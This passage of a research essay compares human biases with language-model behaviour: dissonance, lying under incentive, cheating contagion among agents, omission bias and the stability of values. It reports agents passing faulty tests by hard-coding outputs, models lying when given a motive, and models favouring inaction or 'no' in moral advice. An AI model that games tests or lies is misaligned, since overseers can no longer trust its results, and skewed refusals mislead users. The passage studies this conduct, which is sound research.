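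Later experiments mostly varied choice instead of money. Participants wrote an essay against their own view. Some were first reminded that they were free to refuse, while others were told to write it. The theory predicts that people who feel they had a choice will change their attitudes more, because they cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this on GPT-4o. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral one about the normal distribution. They then told it to ignore the essay because the next task was unrelated, and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales. Ratings of his overall leadership were 1.5 points higher after positive essays than after negative ones, according to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025).

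The second study used 900 conversations. Half the prompts told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. The others ordered it to write a particular kind. On a combined scale, the ratings after positive and negative essays differed by 1.76 standard deviations when GPT-4o was given an order and by 2.32 when it was told it could choose. Differences in essay quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, did not account for the effect of choice.

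Lehr and colleagues point out that these effects are far larger than those in people. This may be partly because standardised effects divide a difference by the spread of the answers, and repeated answers from one model probably vary less than answers from different people.

About three quarters of the gap appeared even when the model was given no choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part could come from the essay itself, because a model that has just produced favourable text about Putin is likely to produce more of it. They argue that the additional effect of choice needs another explanation and call it a functional analogue of human selfhood. They do not mean by this that GPT-4o is conscious.

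Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times, but in some conversations the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings still moved in the direction of the essay in those conversations, although it had written nothing that could conflict with its attitudes. This is strong evidence that the basic shift does not require dissonance. They did not repeat the second study, so the effect of choice remains unexplained. In a published reply, Lehr and colleagues denied anthropomorphising the model and presented new data in their defence.

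The choice effect may have a simpler cause. Someone who volunteers to praise a politician probably likes him, whereas someone who does so on orders may not. A model that has learned this from human writing would predict warmer ratings from a volunteer, whether or not it has anything like a self. The psychologist Daryl Bem similarly proposed that people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as an observer would. One could test this explanation in models by supplying the same essay in every conversation and varying only whether its writer is described as having had a choice.

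The human evidence is also mixed. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the essay experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, while the experiment they based it on had only ten people in each condition. Participants who wrote against their own view changed their attitudes more than those who wrote a neutral essay, but stressing their freedom to choose made no significant difference. Some critics doubted that the instructions had changed how free people felt. Sleegers (2024) addresses this objection on behalf of the replication team in *When replication fails*.

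Lehr and colleagues considered GPT-4o's shift under orders unusual by human standards. But people in the 2024 replication also shifted under orders, and unlike GPT-4o's, their shift did not depend on whether they had a choice. GPT-4o therefore matched the textbook result more closely than the participants did. That could be a sign of recall, because its training text must contain many accounts of the classic experiments and far fewer of the replication.

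A simulation of Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment gives further reason for doubt. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), agents acknowledged the dissonance but did nothing to relieve it until the researchers changed the prompts to offer ways to do so.

GPT-4o therefore shows the same basic behaviour as people, but the cause is probably different. The experiments measured opinions, not compliance, so they are weak evidence about whether a small early concession makes a model more likely to abandon a safety rule later.

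### A reason to lie

A model that repeats a falsehood may believe it, so MASK, a benchmark that Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, separates lying from being wrong. It uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then gives the model a reason to say something else, such as an assignment to defend a company's reputation. A statement that contradicts the model's earlier answers counts as a lie. Many leading models of the time lied often, and larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

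A model given the job of a publicist may lie because it interprets lying as part of the task. In that case, the result measures how far the model puts instructions above honesty. The lie does the same harm to a user who relies on it, whatever the model's reason.

### Cheating after someone else has cheated

In an experiment from *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2009), a confederate finished a task impossibly fast and left with the maximum reward. Participants cheated more if the confederate seemed to belong to their own group and less if he seemed to be an outsider. In a second experiment, the confederate only asked a question about cheating, and participants cheated less. Gino and colleagues concluded that other people's dishonesty influences people partly through the norm it implies. If participants had only learned that they could get away with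 cheating, an outsider's success should have encouraged them too.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, has since presented evidence of fraud in four other articles that Gino co-authored, one of them with Ariely. As far as the blog's authors know, none of Gino's co-authors helped collect the data for those studies. Gino and Ariely maintain their innocence, according to *Inside an Academic Scandal*. The evidence does not concern the 2009 experiments, but it makes it more important that other researchers' work supports their results.

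*Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis with 10,923 participants, found that group members' behaviour is correlated when they interact repeatedly. Learning about others' dishonesty has a less uniform effect. In an experiment that Böhm co-authored, it made women, but not men, more dishonest.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads among AI agents. The 17 preregistered experiments totaled 20,111 agent sessions, most with GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong result, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told agents not to use any trick to pass the test, and to write "ABORT" with an explanation if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong result for that one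 input.

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that could see a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted in a shared record, and 4% among agents that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for Claude models elsewhere, as Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

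Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. On another, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated.

The table compares what strengthens or weakens the effect in people and in Vaid's agents.

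| Condition | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who cheated | An insider's cheating increases cheating, an outsider's reduces it (Gino and colleagues) | A teammate's cheating increases it; no test with outsiders |
| Someone raises the subject | A question about cheating reduces it (Gino and colleagues) | An honest teammate's warning reduces it, from 54 to 18 of 84 agents |
| A new situation | Violations spread mainly to similar norms (*Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*) | 70% cheated again on a similar problem, against 32% without earlier exposure |
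| Stakes | Higher incentives increase joint dishonesty, and harm to third parties reduces it (*Collaborative Dishonesty*) | Not tested |

Two of these rows need qualification. The agents' warning named the faulty test and repeated the rule, so it gave them more information than a question about cheating gives people. The 70% applies to agents that continued in the same conversation; the rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In people, *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* found that workers who had read about celebrities evading taxes stole more at work, and that violations could spread to very different norms once observers had broken the original norm themselves. Every task in Vaid's experiments involved the same kind of rule, so they did not test for this wider spread.

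### Permission or company

Gino and colleagues' explanation for people depends on who cheated, but what the system rewards seems to matter more for agents. Vaid told some agents working alone, with no cheater to copy, that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents with an empty record who weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated. In another experiment, adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

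Lone agents also cheated more often when shown a working cheat with no named author (12 of 60, up from 4 of 60), and attributing the cheat to a successful teammate made no further difference. In a later experiment, however, all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's, while 72 of 84 copied the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt. A teammate may therefore add to the effect, but much of it occurs without one.

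Vaid suggests that the accepted label works as permission. Agents often gave the label as their reason for copying, but stated reasons can be false, so the experiments with labels are better evidence. Admitting in the record that the test was faulty cut copying by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 44%. This drop is what one would expect if agents copied because they thought the operator wanted the passing result.

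Permission cannot fully explain the cheating, because many agents copied cheats that the system had rejected. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw its verdicts cheated. A record of a cheat also shows agents how to do it, and models readily continue patterns in their prompt. The analogy therefore only partly explains the cause. Approval influences agents as it does people, but nothing so far shows that belonging to the group does.

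Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it has passed hidden tests, since early acceptance weakens later warnings. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when an earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record said that the system had accepted it. A warning from a second honest agent helped a good deal. With one unlabelled cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Asch's participants also resisted the group better with an ally, but the agents' allies told them exactly what was wrong.

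### Pressure without anything to lose

The pressure on Vaid's agents came from a conflict in the text. The task required code that passed, but the rule forbade the only way to pass, and each accepted cheat in the record made breaking the rule look more like the expected response. The agents had no job or reputation at stake, and one that wrote "ABORT" faced no penalty.

Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector, on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to recognise when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 was working alone and 1 was explicit permission, a record with an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same record without labels scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and Vaid used a different model than this small one in most of the experiments, but the result fits the idea that an accepted cheat acts as permission.

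In 2026, researchers at Anthropic identified activation patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on programming tests that it could not pass honestly, and strengthening the pattern for calm had the opposite effect. This shows that something inside a model can play part of the role that desperation plays in people, though not that the model feels desperate. It comes closer to showing a shared cause than any result from changing the prompt alone. It also suggests avoiding goals that an agent can reach only by breaking the rules, a precaution that would suit people as well.

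## Preference for inaction and sensitivity to wording in moral judgments

An AI agent that stops work rather than break a rule does no harm itself, but stopping can let harm happen. People often judge causing harm differently from allowing it. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but has fatal side effects in some children. Vaccinating makes a child safer as long as the vaccine kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. Many participants still demanded a much lower risk before they would vaccinate, and some would accept no risk at all.

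The preference for inaction is called omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, a preliminary meta-analysis of 21 samples, found that people's judgments of actions and omissions differed by 0.80 standard deviations on average. This is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology, although the individual findings were inconsistent.

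### Bias or principle

Psychologists have proposed several causes for the preference for inaction. People may feel more causally responsible when they act, since a parent who vaccinates can trace a child's death to the injection, while a parent who doesn't can attribute it to the flu. They may also expect more blame for acting, because an action usually reveals an intention, while someone who did nothing may just have been undecided. Or they may be applying a general norm against doing harm, such as "do not kill", in a case where following it leads to more deaths.

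Whether a preference for inaction is a bias depends partly on one's moral theory. Utilitarians judge choices by their outcomes, so they consider two choices with the same outcome equally good. Many other philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, which would explain why it seems wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. In 1975 James Rachels argued against this view with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head in the bath, and Jones watches him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith. Philosophers who defend the distinction between doing and allowing harm can reply that it may still matter in other cases, where the motives are less wicked.

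Refusing to vaccinate a child is harder to defend on principle than refusing to push the man in the trolley case. Pushing the man harms one person to benefit others, and there are familiar objections to that. A vaccinated child bears the vaccine's risk but also gets its protection, so refusing only exposes the same child to more danger. But the evidence that people are biased against vaccination is also disputed. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that the apparent bias depended on how researchers had asked about it.

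A language model's preference for inaction is therefore not necessarily a mistake. It is a more serious problem if that preference is far stronger than that of the people the model advises, or if the model's advice changes with the wording of the question.

### One dilemma in two wordings

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of being on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question is whether you leave the call to help, and the other is whether you stay on the call rather than help.

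Staying is the inaction in both versions. An adviser with omission bias would recommend staying both times, answering "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. An adviser who just tends to say "no" would answer "no" to both, and so recommend staying in the first case and leaving in the second.

Asking both questions makes it possible to separate the two tendencies. Let a be the rate at which an adviser favours acting, and let b be the amount by which a pull towards "no" lowers the rate of "yes" answers to either question. Then

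yes to "do you act?" = a − b

yes to "do you refrain?" = (1 − a) − b

Suppose a model says yes to the first question 20% of the time and to the second 50% of the time. Adding the two equations gives 0.7 = 1 − 2b, so b is 0.15 and a is 0.35. The model prefers inaction, but less strongly than its answers to the first question suggest. A researcher who asked only the first question would wrongly attribute the whole effect to omission bias.

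### Four studies of people and models

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 for a preference for inaction and sensitivity to wording. Their first study presented 22 dilemmas to the models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In thirteen, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, the benefits of an action conflicted with a moral rule. The other nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, in which self-interest conflicted with the common good.

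On the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that this held whether or not acting would break a moral rule. A strict preference for following rules can't explain this, because it would favour inaction only when acting broke a rule.

According to 404 Media, when asked questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant doing nothing. The models were more altruistic than people overall, but altruism alone should have raised both rates. The gap of almost 50 percentage points between the models' two rates suggests a strong preference for inaction, which people did not show on these questions.

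The preregistered second study had 474 participants (490 in the preprint). It presented the dilemmas in logically equivalent versions to separate taking action from answering "yes". The models still preferred inaction, and most also leaned towards "no" (all except GPT-4o in the preprint), so reversing the question could reverse their advice. People's answers stayed fairly stable across versions.

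For the third study, with 491 participants, Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They asked about a behaviour and its opposite. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models. The models again preferred inaction, while Dolan reports that people did not. Since people showed little bias in these dilemmas, "amplified" does not quite describe the models' bias here.

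The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version Meta trained as a chatbot showed both biases. Neither bias appeared in the pretrained version or in Centaur, a version other researchers trained on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from training models to be chatbots.

This evidence comes from a single model family and does not identify which part of the chatbot training was responsible. Human judges may blame a chatbot more for recommending a harmful action than a harmful omission. Preference training would then teach the model to be cautious because of the judges' reactions, without the model itself expecting blame as a person might. Nobody has shown this for omission bias, but judges' preferences do explain part of models' sycophancy.

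### Changing what happens by default

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 218 dilemmas to vary what will happen if nobody acts, rather than the wording. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, leaving it badly injured on the road, and the driver's friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend.

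If a model answers "no" both times, the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies quickly in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. However, "no" always means inaction in their questions, so a model that just tends to say "no" would give the same two answers. Asking the opposite question in each version would separate the two:

| Situation and question | Prefers inaction | Tends to say "no" | Wants the deer's suffering to end |
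|---|---|---|---|
| Friend waits: "Will you have your friend do it?" | No | No | Yes |
| Friend waits: "Will you hold back?" | Yes | No | No |
| Friend is about to act: "Will you stop your friend?" | No | No | No |
| Friend is about to act: "Will you let your friend go ahead?" | Yes | No | Yes |

Lee and colleagues asked only the first and third of these. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" without giving reasons. The table shows how often 11 of the 13 models gave each combination of answers.

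| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
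| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

A model that was merely inconsistent would say "no" twice about as often as "yes" twice, so the difference between the first two columns measures a preference better than the first column alone. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly prefers inaction or "no", although its answers are among the most consistent. Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o have almost no preference, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leans towards action or "yes". GPT-4o was also the model that did not lean towards "no" in the preprint by Cheung and colleagues, which is some reason to suspect that a lean towards "no" contributes to the other models' scores.

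Lee and colleagues compared two model sizes in each of three families, and in every family the larger model was less likely to say "no" both times. They did not test people on these dilemmas, so the rates can't show whether the bias is stronger in models than in people.

The rates would also be lower on ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues chose difficult ones. They had GPT-4.1 mini answer 657 pairs of questions in the roles of five moral philosophers, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept a dilemma only if at least two of these personas consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The five models they added later, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, answered "no" both times on an average of 16.6% of the selected dilemmas and 7.5% of a random sample from all 657.

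The models answered "no" more often on dilemmas where the personas disagreed more. This resembles Ritov and Baron's finding that uncertainty about a vaccine's risk made people more reluctant to vaccinate. But the measure of disagreement is partly circular. A persona could give only four combinations of answers, and only two of those are consistent about the outcome. Three different combinations counted as strong disagreement, so at least one persona in those cases must have changed its mind when the default changed. The measure may partly identify dilemmas that make language models inconsistent, regardless of how morally difficult they are.

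Lee and colleagues then tried four remedies on eight of the models. One, which psychologists also use with people, was to have the model consider the opposite of its first judgment. This made the problem worse in six of the eight models, and the average rate of answering "no" both times rose from 30.0% to 40.4%. Asking the model to imagine the situation with the default reversed raised the rate to 56.7%. Both prompts made the model state a tentative answer first, and its later reasoning may have served to justify that answer. In the experiments on advice, Gemma 3 12B also stuck to an answer more often when it could see that the answer was its own.

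Reasoning before answering worked better. When the prompt only told models to think step by step, "no" both times fell to 14.0%, but "yes" both times rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. On average, this removed the preference for inaction but left much of the inconsistency. Having the model first state a general moral principle lowered "no" both times to 20.7%, although in Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 49.1% to 89.6%.

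The analogy with human omission bias holds for behaviour. Most of the models lean towards inaction, as people do, and the four that Cheung and colleagues tested did so more strongly than people. The human remedy mostly failed on the models, and their bias may well have a different cause, since it appeared in the chatbot version of Llama but not in the pretrained one. The newest models tested, such as Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5 27B, are older than the leading models of late 2026, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to those.

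### The word, its position and the verdict

Changing meaningless labels on the options can change a model's moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They reproduced its results with Llama 2 7B, then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". This often reversed the model's apparent preferences, such as whether to save the old or the young.

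They also found that the original study had distributed the options unevenly between the labels. Suppose a model picks Case 1 60% of the time whatever it says, and Case 1 is the option that spares the young in 70% of the questions. The model will then spare the young in

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

of cases, and appear to value them more without having considered age at all. With balanced data, some models turned out to have no significant preference on several of the study's dimensions. When Oh and Demberg gave the models scenarios without a moral conflict, accuracy stayed high under all the wordings.

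The answer "no" has a similar problem. In a question that ends with "Answer only with yes or no", "no" is a particular word, it is the last option printed, and it is the negative verdict. A model that often answers "no" could be drawn to any of the three. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them with 1.35 million answers from ten models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly all of the 20 dilemmas came from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. Huang varied three things:

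- **The question.** Some prompts asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed it. Only that one word changed.
- **The order.** The options appeared as "yes or no" or as "no or yes".
- **The labels.** In some prompts, the letters A and B stood for yes and no, and Huang varied which letter meant which.

If a model's bias is toward the word "no", it should disappear when letters replace the words. If the bias is toward the last option, it should reverse when the order of the options is reversed. If the bias remains after both changes, the model tends to affirm or deny whatever the question proposes, regardless of how the answers are worded or ordered.

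Where the yes–no effect was largest, it came almost entirely from the word and its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, for example, had a strong bias toward the word "no". So an apparent moral preference for saying "no" can be an output bias that has little to do with morality. Huang did not test the four models from the 2025 study, but the same kind of bias could explain that study's results.

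Some newer models showed the reverse pattern. GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, had an overall yes–no effect of only −0.08, where 0 means no effect. Its attachment to the verdict was 0.42, but opposing effects almost cancelled it. A test that only compared "approve" with "oppose" would have found almost no effect.

Luna's attachment to the verdict also depended on how Huang reversed the question. The large figure came from changing one verb. When Huang instead rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The large figure may therefore reflect how Luna handles "approve" and "oppose" more than how it would advise someone.

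### Why close decisions are the most sensitive

Huang found that wording had the most effect when a model was nearly undecided. Let θ be the model's view of an action, which Huang measured separately with numerical ratings and which runs from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). If m is the strength of the pull from the wording and s is smaller the more decisive the model is, then the probability that the model favours the action is

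σ((θ + m)/s) under one wording and σ((θ − m)/s) under the other,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Take m = 0.2 and s = 0.2. For an undecided model (θ = 0), the two probabilities are 73% and 27%. For a model strongly in favour (θ = 0.8), they are 99% and 95%. The pull is the same in both cases, but on the second dilemma it hardly shows.

A model can thus pass a consistency test because the dilemmas were easy for it. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and the wording still barely affected it, so it is robust. The wording also had a small average effect on Gemini 3 Flash, but that model was undecided on only three dilemmas, and Huang calculates that the small average came from two large effects in opposite directions. Users are more likely to ask for advice on close decisions than on obvious ones, so average results on a fixed set of dilemmas may understate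 the problem.

Reasoning reduced the effect in several models but did not reliably remove it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the overall yes–no effect moved 0.70 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most extensive reasoning nearly eliminated the tendency to choose the last option, but not the effect of the word itself. In GPT-5.4 mini, the effect rose from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 at low effort and 0.11 at high effort. Models also don't always reason when asked to. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 gave 99.1% of its answers without reasoning.

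Huang's most effective remedy was to have the models describe in their own words what they would do, instead of answering yes or no. Two other models then classified each description. The models committed to a course of action in 97.5% of the descriptions. The two classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the descriptions and never assigned opposite verdicts. The results also closely matched the models' numerical ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87. This suggests that the models' judgments on these dilemmas were fairly stable and that much of the apparent inconsistency came from the answer format.

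Someone reasoning from human psychology would not have thought to test language models for the yes–no effect, the tendency to answer "no". Participants in the 2025 study hardly showed it, and survey researchers have long known of the opposite tendency, to agree with whatever a question proposes. The effect of an option's position does have a rough human counterpart, since people sometimes favour the first or last option in a list.

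### Framing effects that people do have

Other changes of wording do affect people. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 for certain, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble with the same expected result, but only 22% chose the same programme when it was described as 400 people dying. Models do not necessarily share this tendency. In Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B's choices were almost the same whether outcomes were described as gains or losses, unless the prompt named the framing experiment.

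People are also less willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they must do it with their own hands, such as by pushing someone in front of a trolley instead of diverting it. *A moral Turing test* reports the same pattern in two GPT-3.5 models, using scenarios from the psychologist Joshua Greene. This is weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording, because pushing a person and pulling a switch are different acts, and there may be good reasons to judge them differently. The scenarios are also famous, so the models could have learned the usual answers.

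### One adviser for many people

A popular model gives advice with the same bias in every conversation, so its errors add up instead of cancelling out. A cautious friend influences only a handful of people, and someone who asks several friends will probably hear from a bolder one too. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that users send ChatGPT about a billion messages a day, and cites research by Krügel and colleagues suggesting that ChatGPT's moral advice can influence users without their knowing. Cheung and colleagues did not test whether biased advice changes people's decisions, and Maier told Dolan that this remains an open question.

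If people follow the advice, the two tendencies would have different effects. A preference for inaction would favour the status quo for everyone, so more people would stay in their jobs and fewer would report misconduct. A tendency to say "no" would work against whichever option the user mentions. Someone who asks "Should I quit?" would get advice to stay, and someone in the same position who asks "Should I stay?" would get advice to quit.

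A preference for inaction and a tendency to reject whatever is proposed may often lead to the same answer, because people who are considering a change tend to ask about the change. A user can guard against the tendency to reject proposals by describing the situation and asking what the model would do, without proposing an action. This doesn't guard against a preference for inaction, which would appear just as readily in an open-ended answer.

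## Whether values stay the same across contexts and under reflection

A model that changes its verdict when a question says "oppose" instead of "approve" may still have stable values, just as a voter who misreads a ballot does. The hope that a model will keep good values as a person of firm character would combines four separate claims:

- **Wording.** The values are the same however someone asks about them.
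- **Situation.** They are the same in different roles and late in a long conversation.
- **Thinking.** They are the same after more thought about a case.
- **Endorsement.** The agent still accepts them after examining them, when it is free to revise them.

One philosophical account of how values change under reflection is reflective equilibrium, an idea John Rawls introduced in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the point at which a person has adjusted their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. Suppose someone believes that lying is always wrong, but also that one should lie to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. They can add an exception to the principle or give up the judgment, then check the result against other cases and arguments. Rawls held that any judgment is open to revision. He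 did not assume that anyone ever reaches equilibrium, or that everyone would reach the same one.

### How stable people's values are

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged 19 basic human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as independence and a taste for novelty, tend to go together, while opposite ones, such as independence and conformity, conflict. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) summarises tests of this theory in nearly 100 countries. People differ in their priorities, but in most societies they rank caring for those close to them high and dominating others low. People who hold conflicting values may find decisions stressful and gradually move towards a more coherent set.

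*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) cites a large study in which party affiliation stayed the same over almost 40 years. Only a minority of individual attitudes fluctuated, and those changed in small steps.

Their own experiment changed attitudes within minutes by applying the method of the choice-blindness studies to politics. In Sweden, 140 participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political statements from 0 to 100. The software secretly moved two of each participant's answers to the opposite side of the scale, and the experimenter then went over four answers with them, including the altered two. Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own.

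A few minutes later, the participants rated the issues again on paper. Where they had accepted an altered answer, 73% of the new ratings were on the opposite side from the original, compared with 11% where the software had changed nothing. After a week, the figures were 41% and 12%. Half the participants had been required to explain their answers, and the attitudes they had wrongly accepted moved about 10 points further in the first retest than those of participants who gave no explanation. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these findings. Participants were most likely to correct an answer when their original view was extreme and they were confident in it.

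Thinking more carefully doesn't necessarily make judgments more stable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers versions of the trolley problem and of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. The wording and order of the scenarios affected the philosophers' judgments at least as much as those of other academics. Requiring participants to pause and consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce these effects. An earlier draft, *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, reports the same for philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues.

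People's broad priorities can last for years even while their judgments on particular questions are easy to change. A model as steady as a person would show the same pattern.

### Coherent choices and changes of format

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' choices fit together as if they came from a single set of values. They used 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Their method has three steps:

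1. Show the model two outcomes and ask which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Repeat the question in both orders and record how often the model picks each outcome.
2. Give every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the recorded choices as well as possible under the formula P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a value of 0 into a probability of 50% and a value of 1 into about 84%.
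3. Check how well these utilities predict the model's choices on pairs kept out of the fit.

Across 23 models, the predictions became more accurate as the models got larger. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of groups of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. These models also tended to act on their utilities when they could answer freely. For example, when asked which painting they would save from a burning museum, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

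These results are good evidence that large models have orderly preferences when they answer one type of question, but weaker evidence that the preferences hold when the wording changes. The researchers presented each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would pick each outcome half the time and look indifferent rather than inconsistent. Larger models did answer more consistently across versions of the same comparison, but every version forced a choice.

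In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how question format affects models' answers. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. In some versions they reversed the order of the answer options, and in others they asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data.

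Khan and colleagues also challenged one of the best-known findings from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o answer "No preference", it did so in every comparison between countries. When they removed that option, it again favoured some countries over others.

Neither result settles what GPT-4o values. It may have learned to say that all lives count equally while still leaning one way in its choices. But a forced choice can also make a slight lean look enormous. Mazeika and colleagues described the utility of saving N lives in a country as a ln N + b. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between their citizens' lives is

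e^((b₁ − b₂)/a)

With invented values of a = 0.2 and b₁ − b₂ = 0.46, the rate is e^2.3, or about ten to one. But if the two variances add up to 1, the model would choose the favoured country only 68% of the time when the same number of lives was at stake in each. The rate is so high mainly because a is small, which means that the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices.

Moral verdicts may be steadier than survey answers. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral scenarios in two wordings each. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine scenarios. However, ten scenarios is a small sample, and all five models agreed on most of them, whereas wording matters most when a model is nearly undecided.

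### Different roles

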